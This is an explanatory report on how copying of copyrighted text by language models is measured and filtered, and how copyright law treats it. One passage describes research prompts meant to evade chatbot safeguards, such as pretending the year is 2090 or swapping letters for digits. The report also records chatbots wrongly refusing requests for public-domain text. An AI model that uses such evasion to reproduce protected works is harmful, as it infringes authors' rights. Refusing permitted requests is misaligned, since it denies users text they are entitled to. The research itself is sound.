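He et al. tested Anchored Decoding, which blends a full model with a small one, on six pairs of models and passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured copying with six overlap scores. For every pair, Anchored Decoding closed at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the full model and the small one, and its outputs were more fluent and accurate than those of rival methods. When Llama 3.1 70B was paired with a 1.8-billion-parameter model, 53 percent of the claims in the generated biographies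 were correct, compared with 37 percent for token-by-token blocking and 9 percent for the small model alone. The blended system ran about 1.1 times slower than the full model.

Blocking removed at least 75 percent of the excess copying for only one of the six pairs, and that threshold still leaves up to a quarter of it in place. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to blocking, because the researchers built the blocklist from only the single most relevant passage in a collection, to imitate a realistic search. An index of all 16 novels would have blocked more.

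The mathematical guarantee limits how far the blended system can move, on average, from the small model. It sets no maximum length for a copied passage, and a large enough budget allows the system to behave almost exactly like the full model. He and colleagues caution that the guarantee is not a legal certification of non-infringement, and that its practical meaning depends on the small model's training text being free of copyrighted work. A developer also needs the full model's token probabilities, which commercial services usually withhold from customers.

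Another approach uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it writes. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations recorded during recitation and during ordinary writing, so that it can estimate which is happening. *Preventing Memorized Completions through White-Box Filtering*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that probes needed less training data and fewer parameters than text classifiers and worked better on new kinds of material. Its filter discards an output when the probe detects recitation and has the model try again.

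A probe could in principle catch a memorized novel that nobody has indexed, because recitation would show in the model's activations whatever the source. It could also ignore a sentence that matches a web page by coincidence. But the probe cannot identify the source, so the software cannot add a citation or check whether the work is in the public domain. The probe would flag the Gettysburg Address as readily as a recent novel. The developer still has to choose a threshold for the probe's score, and repeated attempts will often fail when the model is almost certain of a passage. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from another supplier cannot add it.

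### Quotations that people want

Exact-match filters can also block text that a user is entitled to. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer who signs as Daniel describes running a legal assistant that analyses documents its users upload, including leases, contracts and police reports. Gemini repeatedly stopped partway through its answers with the RECITATION code and a message that the text might resemble existing copyrighted works. In one case the prompt was about 255,000 tokens long and the answer stopped after 347.

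*Encountering the finishReason*, a post on another Google forum, describes the same problem in software that transcribes documents. The user reports owning the rights to the documents, and the software's purpose was to copy them verbatim. Explaining this in the prompt did not help.

These two users' accounts don't show how common the problem is. Google hasn't published enough about the filter to establish the cause, but contracts and leases are full of standard clauses that also appear on the web. A filter that compares output with an index would flag those clauses whether the model memorized them or copied them from the user's document. It could avoid this by excluding text already in the prompt, as Aerni and colleagues did when they measured overlap. But it would then also let through copies of protected works that a user had pasted in or a search tool had added to the prompt, so a developer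 would need to treat those two sources differently.

Leaving public-domain works out of the index is also difficult because copyrighted books can quote them. A developer who indexes Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, also indexes the lines it quotes from Poe's "The Raven." Unless someone removes those lines, the filter will block a student's request for the poem and attribute the words to Collins.

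The harm depends heavily on what the software does after it finds a match. If Copilot hides a suggestion that matches a common piece of code, the programmer loses it, whereas showing it with a link to a matching file lets the programmer use it and check the licence. A citation does little to fix an answer that reproduces a whole chapter, because the reader still receives the chapter. A developer could combine both approaches by citing short matches and blocking long ones.

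### False alarms when copying is rare

The value of a flag depends on how often real copying occurs. As an illustration, take the 24 verbatim copies that OpenAI's expert found in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Assume that these are all the copies there are, and that a filter catches every one but also wrongly flags one clean conversation in 10,000. It will raise about 2,000 false alarms, so

share of flags that are correct = 24 ÷ (24 + 2,000) ≈ 1.2%

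Nearly 99 percent of the flags are wrong, even though the filter makes the right decision in 99.99 percent of conversations. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean conversation in 833,000. If copying were more common, with a real copy in one conversation in 100, there would be 200,000 copies and about 1,980 false alarms, and 99 percent of the same filter's flags would be correct.

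The false positive rate here is an assumption, and real filters may have a lower or higher one. ChatGPT's existing safeguards also reduced the count, so an unprotected model would probably produce more than 24 copies for a filter to catch.

A developer might reasonably accept these numbers for blocking, since about 2,000 of 20 million conversations lose an answer and most users can rephrase the question. The numbers are a much bigger problem for anyone who uses flags to count copying. A researcher or litigant who treated all 2,024 flags as regurgitation would overstate it by a factor of 84, so someone has to check the flagged passages before using them as evidence. Looking up each passage in the protected text would remove the false hits caused by the Bloom filter's compression, but not standard clauses, long names or lines of Poe, which do match.

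## Can embedding similarity catch paraphrase?

A good paraphrase may not share even three consecutive words with its source, so a filter that looks for shared wording will let it through. Universities faced this problem before AI developers did. Their plagiarism checkers compare student work with a large collection of web pages, papers and earlier essays, and report the share of the text that matches. Students found they could lower that share with software that replaces words with synonyms.

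### Rewording defeats text matching

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports experiments from 2021 and 2022 that measured how well rewording hides copied text. In one, researchers copied paragraphs from Wikipedia, research preprints and student theses and reworded them with two commercial tools, SpinBot and SpinnerChief. They submitted 160 documents to the plagiarism checkers Turnitin and PlagScan. The table gives the average share of text each checker reported as matching.

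| Version of the text | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, preprints | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy | 98.7% | 84.0% | 65.0% | 44.6% |
| SpinnerChief, default setting | 74.5% | 58.5% | 19.1% | 9.2% |
| SpinnerChief, stronger setting | 50.1% | 38.8% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

SpinnerChief replaced 12.6 percent of the words at its default setting and 19.4 percent at the stronger one. If the replacements fall at random, the unbroken runs between them average about seven and four words, respectively. Replacing about one word in five hid nearly all the copying from PlagScan and half of the Wikipedia text from Turnitin.

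SpinBot changed about as many words as SpinnerChief's stronger setting but lowered the match rates much further, so match rates depend on more than the number of words changed. SpinBot also damaged the text, for example by turning "a mathematically rigorous approach to quantum field theory" into "a numerically thorough way to deal with quantum field hypothesis".

Turnitin matched only 5.4 percent of the text that the researchers had copied word for word from the student theses, apparently because its collection contained few of those theses. Comparing meaning instead of words would not help, because a detector can't match text to a source it doesn't have.

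The experiment was small, with at most 20 documents behind each figure, and it tested software that is now about five years old. But language models had already made the checkers' task harder by 2022, when the researchers repeated the test with paragraphs paraphrased by GPT-3. Counting a paragraph as caught if PlagScan matched more than half of it, they found that PlagScan's F1 score was 49 to 50 percent, the same as random guessing. People did little better, correctly judging whether a text was original or machine-paraphrased 53 percent of the time for GPT-3, compared with 82 percent for SpinnerChief.

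The standard test collections of the time gave developers little help with detecting paraphrase. The best known came from PAN, a series of workshops on plagiarism detection and related problems. Wahle notes that PAN's altered copies came from simple procedures, such as removing or replacing words at random, that didn't preserve the meaning. A detector could do well on them without being able to recognise a fluent paraphrase.

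### Detectors that never see the source

The researchers also trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. The training set was about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, roughly half of which SpinBot had rewritten. The classifiers had to decide whether a tool had rewritten a new paragraph, without seeing any possible source.

The thesis compares 73.42 percent for its best classifier, a neural network called Longformer, with 78.40 percent for people, but the two figures describe different texts. Longformer's figure is its average on text from SpinnerChief's stronger setting, while the human figure is the average accuracy of 73 people who judged text from SpinBot. Longformer scored above 99 percent on SpinBot text. In a separate test, 32 people averaged 65.59 percent on ten Wikipedia excerpts, six of which SpinnerChief had rewritten. Longformer scored 63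 and 67 percent on Wikipedia text from SpinnerChief's two settings. On comparable material, then, Longformer was far better than people at recognising text from SpinBot, whose output it had trained on, and about as good as people at recognising text from SpinnerChief.

Simpler classifiers, which represented each paragraph by the average of its words' embeddings, carried over even less well to a different paraphrasing tool. The best scored 84 to 90 percent on SpinBot text. They had mostly learned patterns specific to SpinBot, and scored only 59 to 60 percent on text from SpinnerChief's default setting, where guessing would score about 50.

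A follow-up study in 2021 used three neural models both to reword text and to detect rewording. Each model was best at detecting its own changes, with average scores of 80 to 86 percent, compared with about 73 percent on text that another model had reworded. In the 2022 experiments, GPT-3 was the best detector of its own paraphrases, but it scored only 64 to 67 percent.

Even a perfect classifier for machine-written text would be of little use against regurgitation, because a chatbot's answers are all machine-written, whether copied or not. A developer still has to compare each answer with a source.

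### Same meaning, different history

A paraphrase should have a high cosine similarity to its source because the two mean nearly the same thing, but a text written independently of the source can mean nearly the same thing too.

A high embedding similarity score doesn't show that a text was copied, because an embedding of the text's content doesn't record where the text came from. Suppose a newspaper reports that a river flooded a town on Tuesday night and forced 400 people from their homes. One chatbot rewords the report sentence by sentence, another summarises it in two lines, and a rival newspaper's reporter, who was in the town, writes an independent account. All three texts can score high against the original report because they contain the same facts.

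An example from the GPT-3 experiments shows how little information the scores are based on. The original sentence was "Later in his career, Gates has pursued many business and philanthropic endeavors." The table gives three machine paraphrases of it. BERTScore compares meaning, while ROUGE-L and BLEU compare wording.

| Paraphrase | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Later, his time was allocated to business and philanthropic endeavors." | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
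| "Later in his career, Gates focused on business and charity." | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| "Gates focused on business and charitable efforts later in his career." | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The last sentence has the lowest overlap in wording and almost the highest BERTScore, so comparing meaning does catch what comparing wording would miss. But the sentence also states a well-known fact in ordinary English, so a journalist who had never seen the original could easily have written it, and it would get the same score.

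The researchers chose the last sentence for their collection because they wanted paraphrases that scored as similar in meaning to the source but not similar in wording. They generated several candidates for each source and kept the one that best met both criteria. Anyone who wants to get past a text-matching filter can use the same procedure.

Wahle and colleagues also had T5 and GPT-3 paraphrase 500 originals that people had paraphrased too, and compared the average BERTScores. The human paraphrases scored 76 percent against the originals and the machine paraphrases 79 percent. The human and machine paraphrases scored 81 percent against each other, although neither was a rewording of the other. Wahle and colleagues suggest this is because the models had human paraphrases as examples to imitate, which makes the two sets less independent than two journalists rewording the same source would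 be. Still, the most similar texts were two versions of a common source, so a high score can't show which text came from which.

### What running the code shows

Such confusions are hard to measure in prose because there is no independent test of whether two passages express the same content. With computer code, researchers can run two functions and check whether they produce the same results.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared how code behaves to look for copying that text comparison misses. They took functions from the training data of four open models, gave each model the first line of a function and some of the code before it, and had the model write the rest. An AI coding agent made up ten sets of inputs, ran the original and the model's version on each, and compared everything the two did, including return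 values, files written and any errors.

The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

1. The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80 percent of the inputs.
2. The two texts were not near-copies, which the researchers defined as a BLEU score below 0.75.
3. A reference model, as similar as possible but without the same exposure to the code, didn't produce an equivalent function.

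Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the functions met all three criteria, depending on the model and programming language. In one case, the original function had hardcoded values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with a completely different structure and a BLEU score of only 0.26, but it used the same values and behaved identically to the original on 80 percent of the inputs, while the reference model's version didn't match on any.

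For OLMo 3 32B, comparing text would have missed 92.2 percent of the functions that the researchers flagged by running the code. Conversely, 66.9 percent of the functions flagged by text comparison didn't behave like the original. Some of these shared only standard code or comments with it, but others were real copies with a small mistake. In a program that simulates spreading dust, the model reproduced almost the whole function but overwrote a number where the original added to it. The copy failed the behavioural test because its results matched on only 70 percent of the inputs.

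The 80 percent rule is itself a threshold, and the tests behind it aren't fully repeatable. When two different AI agents tested the same functions, their scores had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The percentages also cover only functions that another model selected as having logic a company might want to protect, which made up 7 to 10 percent of the functions sampled.

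### How well embeddings did

Running each function took two to five minutes, so the researchers checked whether faster measures could predict the result. In 89 of the 4,510 Python functions they used, the model's version behaved like the original. The middle column below gives the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen equivalent function above a randomly chosen one that is not equivalent, where guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the share of the 89 that a measure caught when its cut-off wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others.

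| Measure | Chance of correct ranking | Equivalent functions caught |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.83 | 29% |
| Edit similarity | 0.82 | 26% |
| CodeBLEU, which also compares the code's structure | 0.83 | 34% |
| Four embedding models | 0.81–0.82 | 27–30% |
| Best AI judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.94 | 68% |

The embeddings did no better than BLEU. At the 1 percent setting, they would catch about 25 of the 89 equivalent functions and wrongly flag about 44 others, so only a little over a third of their flags would be correct. In the other programming languages, the embedding models caught 14 to 31 percent of equivalent functions, again close to BLEU.

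One example shows why no cut-off works well. A function in the training data builds a web request for Baidu's translation service. OLMo 3 32B reproduced it closely enough to match the original on every input. The reference model wrote a plausible function for the same purpose, but it matched the original on no input because it used the wrong range of random numbers and a different address.

| Measure | Reference model's wrong version | OLMo's memorized version |
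|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour when run | 0% | 100% |
| Four embedding models | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.77 |

All four embedding models gave the wrong function a similarity score of at least 0.97. A cut-off separating it from the memorized version would have to fall in a gap of 0.01 or 0.02, and a different pair of functions would need a different cut-off. BLEU separated the two much more clearly because the memorized version's wording was close to the original, but BLEU would have failed on the function with the city values.

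This test was harder for embeddings than everyday filtering is. Every model's version began from the same first line as the original, so all of them were about the same subject as the original. Most chatbot answers have nothing to do with a given protected work, and an embedding can easily set those aside. It is harder to distinguish a paraphrase from other texts on the same subject.

The AI judge did better because it read both functions and reasoned about whether they would do the same thing. But it caught between 37 and 68 percent, depending on the prompt.

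### Common solutions

As with predictable prose, a function that behaves exactly like the original may not be memorized, because many programming tasks have an obvious solution. In C, the reference model for OLMo 3 32B produced an equivalent function 6.3 percent of the time. Without the reference model for comparison, all of those functions would have looked memorized.

The same problem affects near-verbatim copying. OLMo 3 32B produced near-copies of 1.6 percent of the functions in one Python set, and the reference model produced near-copies of 1.2 percent. Only 0.5 percent of the functions had a near-copy from OLMo but none from the reference model.

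For a reference, Meeus and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before the training stage that included the code under test. Training a second model on everything except that code would be more exact but would cost too much. The later model's extra training may have made it better at writing code in general, so some of the apparent memorization could be improved skill. The earlier checkpoint had also already seen some of the code, which can hide memorization.

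A developer could make the same comparison for prose by asking an earlier copy of a model for the same article and comparing both answers with the original. If both score 0.9, the score mostly reflects the subject. If only the later model scores that high, the result is more suspicious, but as with code, the later model may know more about the subject.

### Plots, characters and facts

A model can copy a novel non-literally without closely paraphrasing any passage. COPYBENCH, the 2024 test by Chen and colleagues, therefore checks a story against lists of the book's events and characters.

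The character check searches for names. The researchers took first names, last names and aliases from study guides to 118 novels, with an average of nine characters per book, and left out any character mentioned in the prompt. A story counts as copying characters if it contains more than three of the remaining characters. Measured against human readers' judgments, this check had an F1 score of 0.96, while the event check scored 0.76.

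The two checks can disagree about the same story. Llama 3 70B wrote one that shared five characters with the first Harry Potter book, which is over the character limit, but only three events, which is under the limit of five. The name check is also easy to evade, because a story that kept the whole plot but renamed every character would score zero.

Larger models copied more by every measure.

| Type of copying | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
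|---|---|---|
| Close to the book's wording | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Events | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| Characters | 4.5% | 15.6% |

The larger model also did better on factual questions about the books, scoring 40.0 out of 100 compared with 18.6 for the smaller model. Knowing a book's plot is closely related to being able to repeat it in a new story. Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks runs of words from the protected books during generation. It reduced copying of the wording but not of events or characters.

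Unlike an embedding, a list of events lets a reader see which events matched and judge whether they are distinctive. Many stories have an orphan who discovers a hidden talent, but few share a particular sequence of scenes at a particular school. Whether copying such a sequence infringes copyright is a legal question.

In tests of word-for-word continuation, the researchers also tried a neural similarity measure, but it followed ROUGE-L so closely that they reported only ROUGE-L. Comparing meaning adds little when outputs either repeat a passage or diverge from it.

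### Exact wording leaves a trace

Embeddings give two good paraphrases nearly the same score, but a language model can assign them different probabilities. Wei and colleagues tested this in the Hubble models with pairs of paraphrased sentences. They inserted only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, into the training text. After training, they checked which sentence in each pair the model gave the higher probability.

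If the model had learned only the meaning, it would have picked the inserted sentence about half the time. It did better than chance after seeing the sentence as few as four times, so a few copies can teach a model a sentence's wording as well as its meaning.

The result concerns probabilities and doesn't mean the model would write the sentence for a user. The test also requires the model's token probabilities and a second version with the same meaning, and for a newspaper article, someone would have to write that version. But the test measures the difference between one wording and another, which an embedding discards.

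The researchers also had a language model write varied versions of invented biographies, then trained Hubble models on those instead of on repeated exact copies. When given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied versions recalled personal details more accurately than the one trained on exact copies, at least when the biographies appeared many times. A model can therefore learn a text's facts thoroughly without having any single version to repeat. If it then states those facts, comparing embeddings will show a close match with the training text, but a word-for-word search may find none.

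This didn't work for every kind of material. When the training text contained paraphrased questions from a multiple-choice exam, the model still failed to answer the original questions.

### Searching the whole training set

All of these comparisons began with a known source. A developer who wanted to catch paraphrases of anything in the training text would have to search all of it, and the numbers become very large. Wei and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's training text as 15 trillion tokens. Divided into passages of 50 tokens, that is 300 billion passages, each with its own embedding. If an embedding has 1,000 numbers that take up four bytes each, the total is

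300 billion × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 1.2 petabytes

A Bloom filter of every ten-token run in the same text, at ten bits per run, would take up about 19 terabytes, roughly a sixtieth of the space the embeddings need. A developer might overlap the passages by half so that a copied sentence doesn't fall across a boundary, but this would double the size of the embeddings. Software can compress the embeddings and skip most of the comparisons, but it will then miss some matches. The developer would also have to re-embed the whole training text after changing embedding models.

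False matches are a bigger problem than storage. Suppose an unrelated passage exceeds the cut-off only once in a million comparisons. A single 50-token passage from a chatbot's answer would still falsely match about 300,000 of the 300 billion passages in the training text. To expect fewer than one false match, a system would need an error rate below one in 300 billion, and confirming that rate would take hundreds of billions of test pairs. The matches would also cluster, since an answer about a well-known event would resemble hundreds of news reports.

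### Ranking candidates for people to check

The same cut-off is much more useful with a small collection. A publisher with 1,000 articles of 1,350 tokens each has 27,000 passages. At one error per million comparisons, a reviewer would see about one false match for every 37 passages checked. A person can check those matches for a few hundred disputed outputs, but not for every answer a popular chatbot gives.

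Embedding scores are also better for ranking candidates than for classifying them. In the Python test by Meeus and colleagues, about one function in 50 behaved like the original, but among the functions with the highest embedding scores, more than one in three did. BLEU ranked functions just as well, but its scores agreed only moderately with the embedding scores, so a reviewer who checked the top of both lists would probably find functions that either list alone would miss. An AI judge could then sort the candidates before anyone spent minutes running each one.

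Embeddings can also help find patterns across many texts, where individual errors matter less. The researchers used them to count the near-duplicates of each function in the training data, leaving out those that also shared much of the wording. Python functions the model reproduced in a different form had an average of 83 near-duplicates, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.90, which the wrong translation function would have passed easily, so some of the near-duplicates probably did something different. The difference is still large enough to suggest that removing near-duplicates by meaning, as well as by wording, would reduce this kind of memorization.

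A high score for any single text justifies only a closer look. The reviewer needs to see the two passages side by side, along with the full prompt, and check which details could have come from elsewhere. Wahle argues that a team of experts should make the final decision in plagiarism cases, because a false accusation can ruin a researcher's career.

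## Does copyright law set a length or score at which copying becomes infringement?

Copyright law in the United States and the European Union sets no length or similarity score at which copying becomes infringement. Courts compare the two texts, leave out the parts that copyright doesn't protect, and consider how the copier used the rest. The closest thing to a statutory threshold is a German presumption about excerpts of up to 160 characters posted on upload platforms.

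### What a copyright owner has to prove

In the United States, a copyright owner who sues over a chatbot's answer has to prove copying in fact, meaning that the wording came from the owner's work. Two people who independently write the same sentence don't infringe each other's copyright. The owner also has to prove substantial similarity, meaning that the answer took enough of the work's protected expression to count as a copy. Even then, the defendant can win if an exception applies, the most important being fair use.

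Extraction research mainly helps establish copying in fact, because a long match that passes a matched comparison very probably came from the training text. But a novelist has no claim to the matching words if they are, for example, a Bible verse quoted in the novel.

US federal appeals courts test substantial similarity in different ways. Lemley and Cooper give the example of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states and uses a two-part test. The extrinsic part objectively compares the two works, and the intrinsic part concerns how an ordinary observer responds to them. An expert witness could offer an overlap score as evidence in the objective comparison, but the score would be weak evidence of an ordinary reader's response. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has asked since a 1946 music case how much the defendant took of what pleases lay listeners.

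Neither court requires identical text. In 1947 the Ninth Circuit wrote that infringement includes copying "with more or less colorable alterations to disguise the piracy", where "colorable" means superficial. A near-verbatim copy that an exact-match filter misses can still infringe.

### Removing what the author doesn't own

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas themselves. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that US courts first filter out unprotected material and then compare only what remains. The filtered material includes facts, ideas, text in the public domain, and stock elements that any writer on the subject would use, such as a detective's shabby office. Idioms and standard phrases are generally unprotected for the same reason.

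Filtering can reverse the order in which a similarity score ranks two outputs. Suppose a 100-word newspaper passage contains a 40-word statement by the mayor, which the newspaper doesn't own, and 60 words by the reporter. One chatbot answer repeats 50 words of the passage, made up of the whole statement and ten of the reporter's words. Another repeats 25 words, all of them the reporter's.

| Answer | Share of the passage repeated | Share of the reporter's own words repeated |
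|---|---|---|
| Mayor's statement plus ten other words | 50% | 17% |
| 25 of the reporter's words | 25% | 42% |

An overlap score would rank the first answer as the closer copy, although the second took more of what the newspaper can protect. A court would also discount the facts in the reporter's sentences, which a word count cannot identify.

How close a copy has to be to infringe also depends on how much of the work remains after filtering. Haviv and colleagues call protection "thin" when a work consists mostly of facts or conventional elements, as many news reports do. Thin protection covers only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying, so an exact-match score fits these works fairly well. A novel with developed characters gets "thick" protection, and an output can infringe by reproducing its characters and narrative structure in new words. COPYBENCH, which tests for copied events and characters,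 found such outputs even where the wording hardly overlapped.

The same material may become more or less protected over time. Fictional characters can gain protection as their authors develop them, while wording or design that a whole industry adopts can lose it. Popularity alone doesn't remove protection, so a program can't treat a phrase as free to use just because it appears on thousands of web pages.

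### The belief in a safe number of words

The U.S. Copyright Office says in *Can I Use Someone Else's Work?* that there are "no legal rules permitting the use of a specific number of words", and the same goes for musical notes and percentages of a work. Crediting the source doesn't replace permission either, so a filter that adds a citation to a copied article may help the reader without making the copy lawful.

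Whether a quotation is lawful usually depends on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index*, a guide to past decisions, explains the four factors that courts weigh:

- **Purpose.** Courts favour uses that add something new, such as criticism or research, over uses that substitute for the original. Noncommercial use also helps.
- **Nature of the work.** Copying from a factual work is easier to justify than copying from a novel or song.
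- **Amount taken.** Courts consider the importance of the copied part as well as its size.
- **Market effect.** Courts ask whether the use harms sales of the original, or would do so if it became widespread.

A short passage can weigh heavily against the copier if it is the "heart" of the work. In 1985, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had published about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. The manuscript was about 200,000 words long, so the quotations made up roughly 0.15 percent of it. Courts have also sometimes found it fair to use an entire work.

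A similarity score measures only part of one fair use factor, the amount taken. If a chatbot reproduces a whole poem, the score is the same whether a student asked for a line-by-line analysis or a website operator wanted free text for a page that competes with the poet's book, but a court could well treat the two cases differently.

US courts also excuse trivial copying, which lawyers call de minimis, and this too has no fixed size limit. Lemley and Cooper point out that courts have considered how long a copied work is visible in a film, as well as the lighting and camera angle. A work shown in full in the background of a scene can count as trivial if an ordinary viewer wouldn't notice it.

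European law is stricter about small amounts. Mueller, Görge and colleagues note in *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) that it has no de minimis exception. Even a short extract is protected if it is original enough to be its author's own intellectual creation. The EU's Court of Justice set out that principle in a 2009 case about eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. An EU exception for quotation can apply, but only if the new text engages with the quoted words, for instance to illustrate a point or defend an opinion.

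### Germany's 160 characters

Germany passed a law in 2021 on the copyright liability of platforms that host users' uploads. These platforms must block copyrighted works when the owners request it and supply the necessary information, and many do so with automated matching. To keep the software from removing lawful quotations and parodies, the law creates a category of "uses presumably authorised by law" (as translated in Kluwer Copyright Blog, *The impact of the German implementation of Art 17 CDSM Directive*, 2022), which platforms generally must not block in advance.

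One way into the category is through a "minor use". For text, the German wording in GEMA's copy of the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) is "Nutzungen bis zu 160 Zeichen je eines Textes", or uses of up to 160 characters of any one text. (GEMA is a German society that collects royalties for musicians.) The limits for other media are 15 seconds of film or sound and 125 kilobytes for an image. A text excerpt of this length benefits from the presumption only if it meets all these conditions:

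1. It appears in user-generated content on a platform that the law covers.
2. The content contains less than half of the other person's work.
3. The user has combined the excerpt with other content.
4. The use has no commercial purpose, or brings in only insignificant income.

The law then presumes that an exception such as quotation, parody or pastiche covers the use. The copyright owner can rebut this through a complaint, and the platform must have an impartial person, not software, decide it within a week. The post normally stays online in the meantime. A trusted owner can have it blocked immediately, but only after a person has reviewed it and the owner has declared that it seriously harms the work's commercial use. The platform must also pay the author for these presumed uses, even for an excerpt of 160 characters.

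An excerpt of 161 characters is not presumed unlawful. Before blocking an excerpt over the character limit at upload, the platform must let the user mark it as legally permitted. If the user does so, the excerpt is also presumed lawful, as long as the post meets the conditions on combination and share of the work. The character limit therefore mostly determines whether the user has to mark the excerpt.

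The presumption doesn't fit a chatbot's answer, because the law covers services that store and publish large amounts of material uploaded by others. A chatbot generates its text itself, usually for a company that sells access to it. A user who posts a chatbot's answer on a video or social platform might benefit from the presumption, but the chatbot's developer would not.

### Turning the presumption into a chatbot test

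Mueller and colleagues nevertheless used the 160-character figure to test seven chatbots, in versions available by January 2024. They reasoned that the presumption of legality can't apply above 160 characters, so they presumed that any longer reproduction was an infringement. The statute doesn't presume this. Under it, a longer excerpt only loses one of the ways to be presumed legal.

Mueller and colleagues preferred a threshold of 160 characters to the 50-word limit in *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier test by Karamolegkou and colleagues. The 50-word limit came from common practice, which Mueller and colleagues say has no legal force in Europe. They also had a technical reason, since earlier work on newspaper articles had found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters. A match above 160 could therefore also count as evidence of memorization. Their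 threshold is about 27 words, shorter than the 37 that extraction researchers usually require.

The researchers chose 20 popular books still in copyright and 20 in the public domain. They wrote 29 prompt templates that asked for as much original text as possible, for example by requesting a full first chapter. Some were designed to evade safeguards by telling the model to pretend that the year was 2090, or to replace certain letters with digits. A program searched the answers for passages from the books. It allowed a single changed, missing or added word if the two words before it matched, which raised the number of matches by 52.5 percent over exact comparison. Allowing two changed words in a row produced false matches.

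The table shows the average number of characters per book that fell in matches longer than 160 characters, added up across all the prompts.

| Chatbot | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 774.5 | 33,034.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5 | 2,716.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 697.2 | 1,898.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 521.7 | 3,446.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 3.6 | 158.5 |
| Luminous 70B | 6.2 | 217.8 |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 0.3 | 0.0 |

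Comparing the two columns is more informative than reading the first alone. GPT-4 and Llama 2 reproduced similar amounts of copyrighted text, but GPT-4 reproduced about 43 times as much from public-domain books as from copyrighted ones, while Llama 2 reproduced less than three times as much. GPT-4 could evidently reproduce a lot of text but usually didn't when a book was in copyright. OpenGPT-X looks safest in the first column, but it could barely reproduce any text at all. Safeguards may not explain all of the difference between the columns, since excerpts from public-domain books are more common in training text.

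The researchers also labelled samples of the answers by hand to count refusal errors. GPT-4 reproduced long copyrighted passages in about 7 percent of cases and wrongly refused requests for public-domain text in 18 to 19 percent. GPT-3.5 reproduced long copyrighted passages in only 1 percent of cases but wrongly refused public-domain requests in 35 to 91 percent. GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of an old book but wrongly described the book as in copyright.

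These models are nearly three years old, so the rates are out of date. The method is still useful for comparing models under a fixed rule, but a match above 160 characters is only a potential infringement. The program couldn't tell whether a passage was part of a lawful quotation. The researchers also treated summaries as lawful because copyright doesn't protect ideas, although a detailed retelling of a novel can copy more than ideas.

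### What the EU code asks of developers

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to using appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training text in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to warn users against such uses in the documentation.

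The code's copyright chapter sets no similarity metric, match length or acceptable error rate. A developer could adopt Mueller and colleagues' 160-character threshold, a 50-token filter or something else, but would have to argue that the choice was appropriate. Because the commitment concerns infringing outputs, a low score is at most evidence that the safeguard works.

### Memorization as a stand-in for infringement

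Haviv and colleagues argue against using memorization as a proxy for infringement. Tests of memorization may overstate the legal risk, because a model can memorize text that copyright doesn't protect, such as phone numbers or standard notices. They may also understate it, because an image model can produce a recognisable Super Mario without copying any particular training picture, and a test that searches for copies of training data would miss this.

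Haviv and colleagues propose judging outputs by risk instead. They ask whether the output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal or non-literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether a similar output would arise without access to the original. The last question resembles the matched comparison that memorization researchers use, but here it helps assess legal risk. They treat benchmark scores as reasons to investigate or add safeguards, and leave the finding of infringement to a fuller analysis that includes fair use.

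They also dispute that extraction proves the model itself is a copy of the work. Ordinary software can open a PDF without knowing its contents, but extracting a work from a model often requires carefully designed prompts and part of the original text. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which doesn't show that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

Lemley and Cooper reject this comparison. In the brain-scan experiments, a separate system turns the signal into a picture, but in extraction the model itself writes the text. The prompt only brings out what the weights already encode. They also object that researchers have repeatedly extracted creative works, which are far from generic.

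The question is when a model that can probably produce a work counts as a copy under the US Copyright Act. The Act requires a work to be "fixed" in a physical object stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. A compressed music file meets this requirement although its data look nothing like a song. Microsoft Word doesn't contain every novel that someone could type with it, because the typist would have to supply the whole text. A language model falls between these two cases, and where it falls depends on how much the user has to do to get the text.

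They reach a tentative answer by looking at how easily a work comes out:

- **Reliable extraction.** Llama 3.1 70B produces the first Harry Potter novel the same way on every run, so a court would probably find a copy in the model.
- **No extraction.** The same model doesn't reproduce *Sandman Slim*, so as far as current methods can show, it contains no copy of that novel in the legal sense.
- **Rare extraction.** If a work appears only once in thousands of varied attempts, the model probably holds the ingredients for a copy but no copy. The other outputs don't exist in the model in advance, so it is hard to say that the one matching output does.

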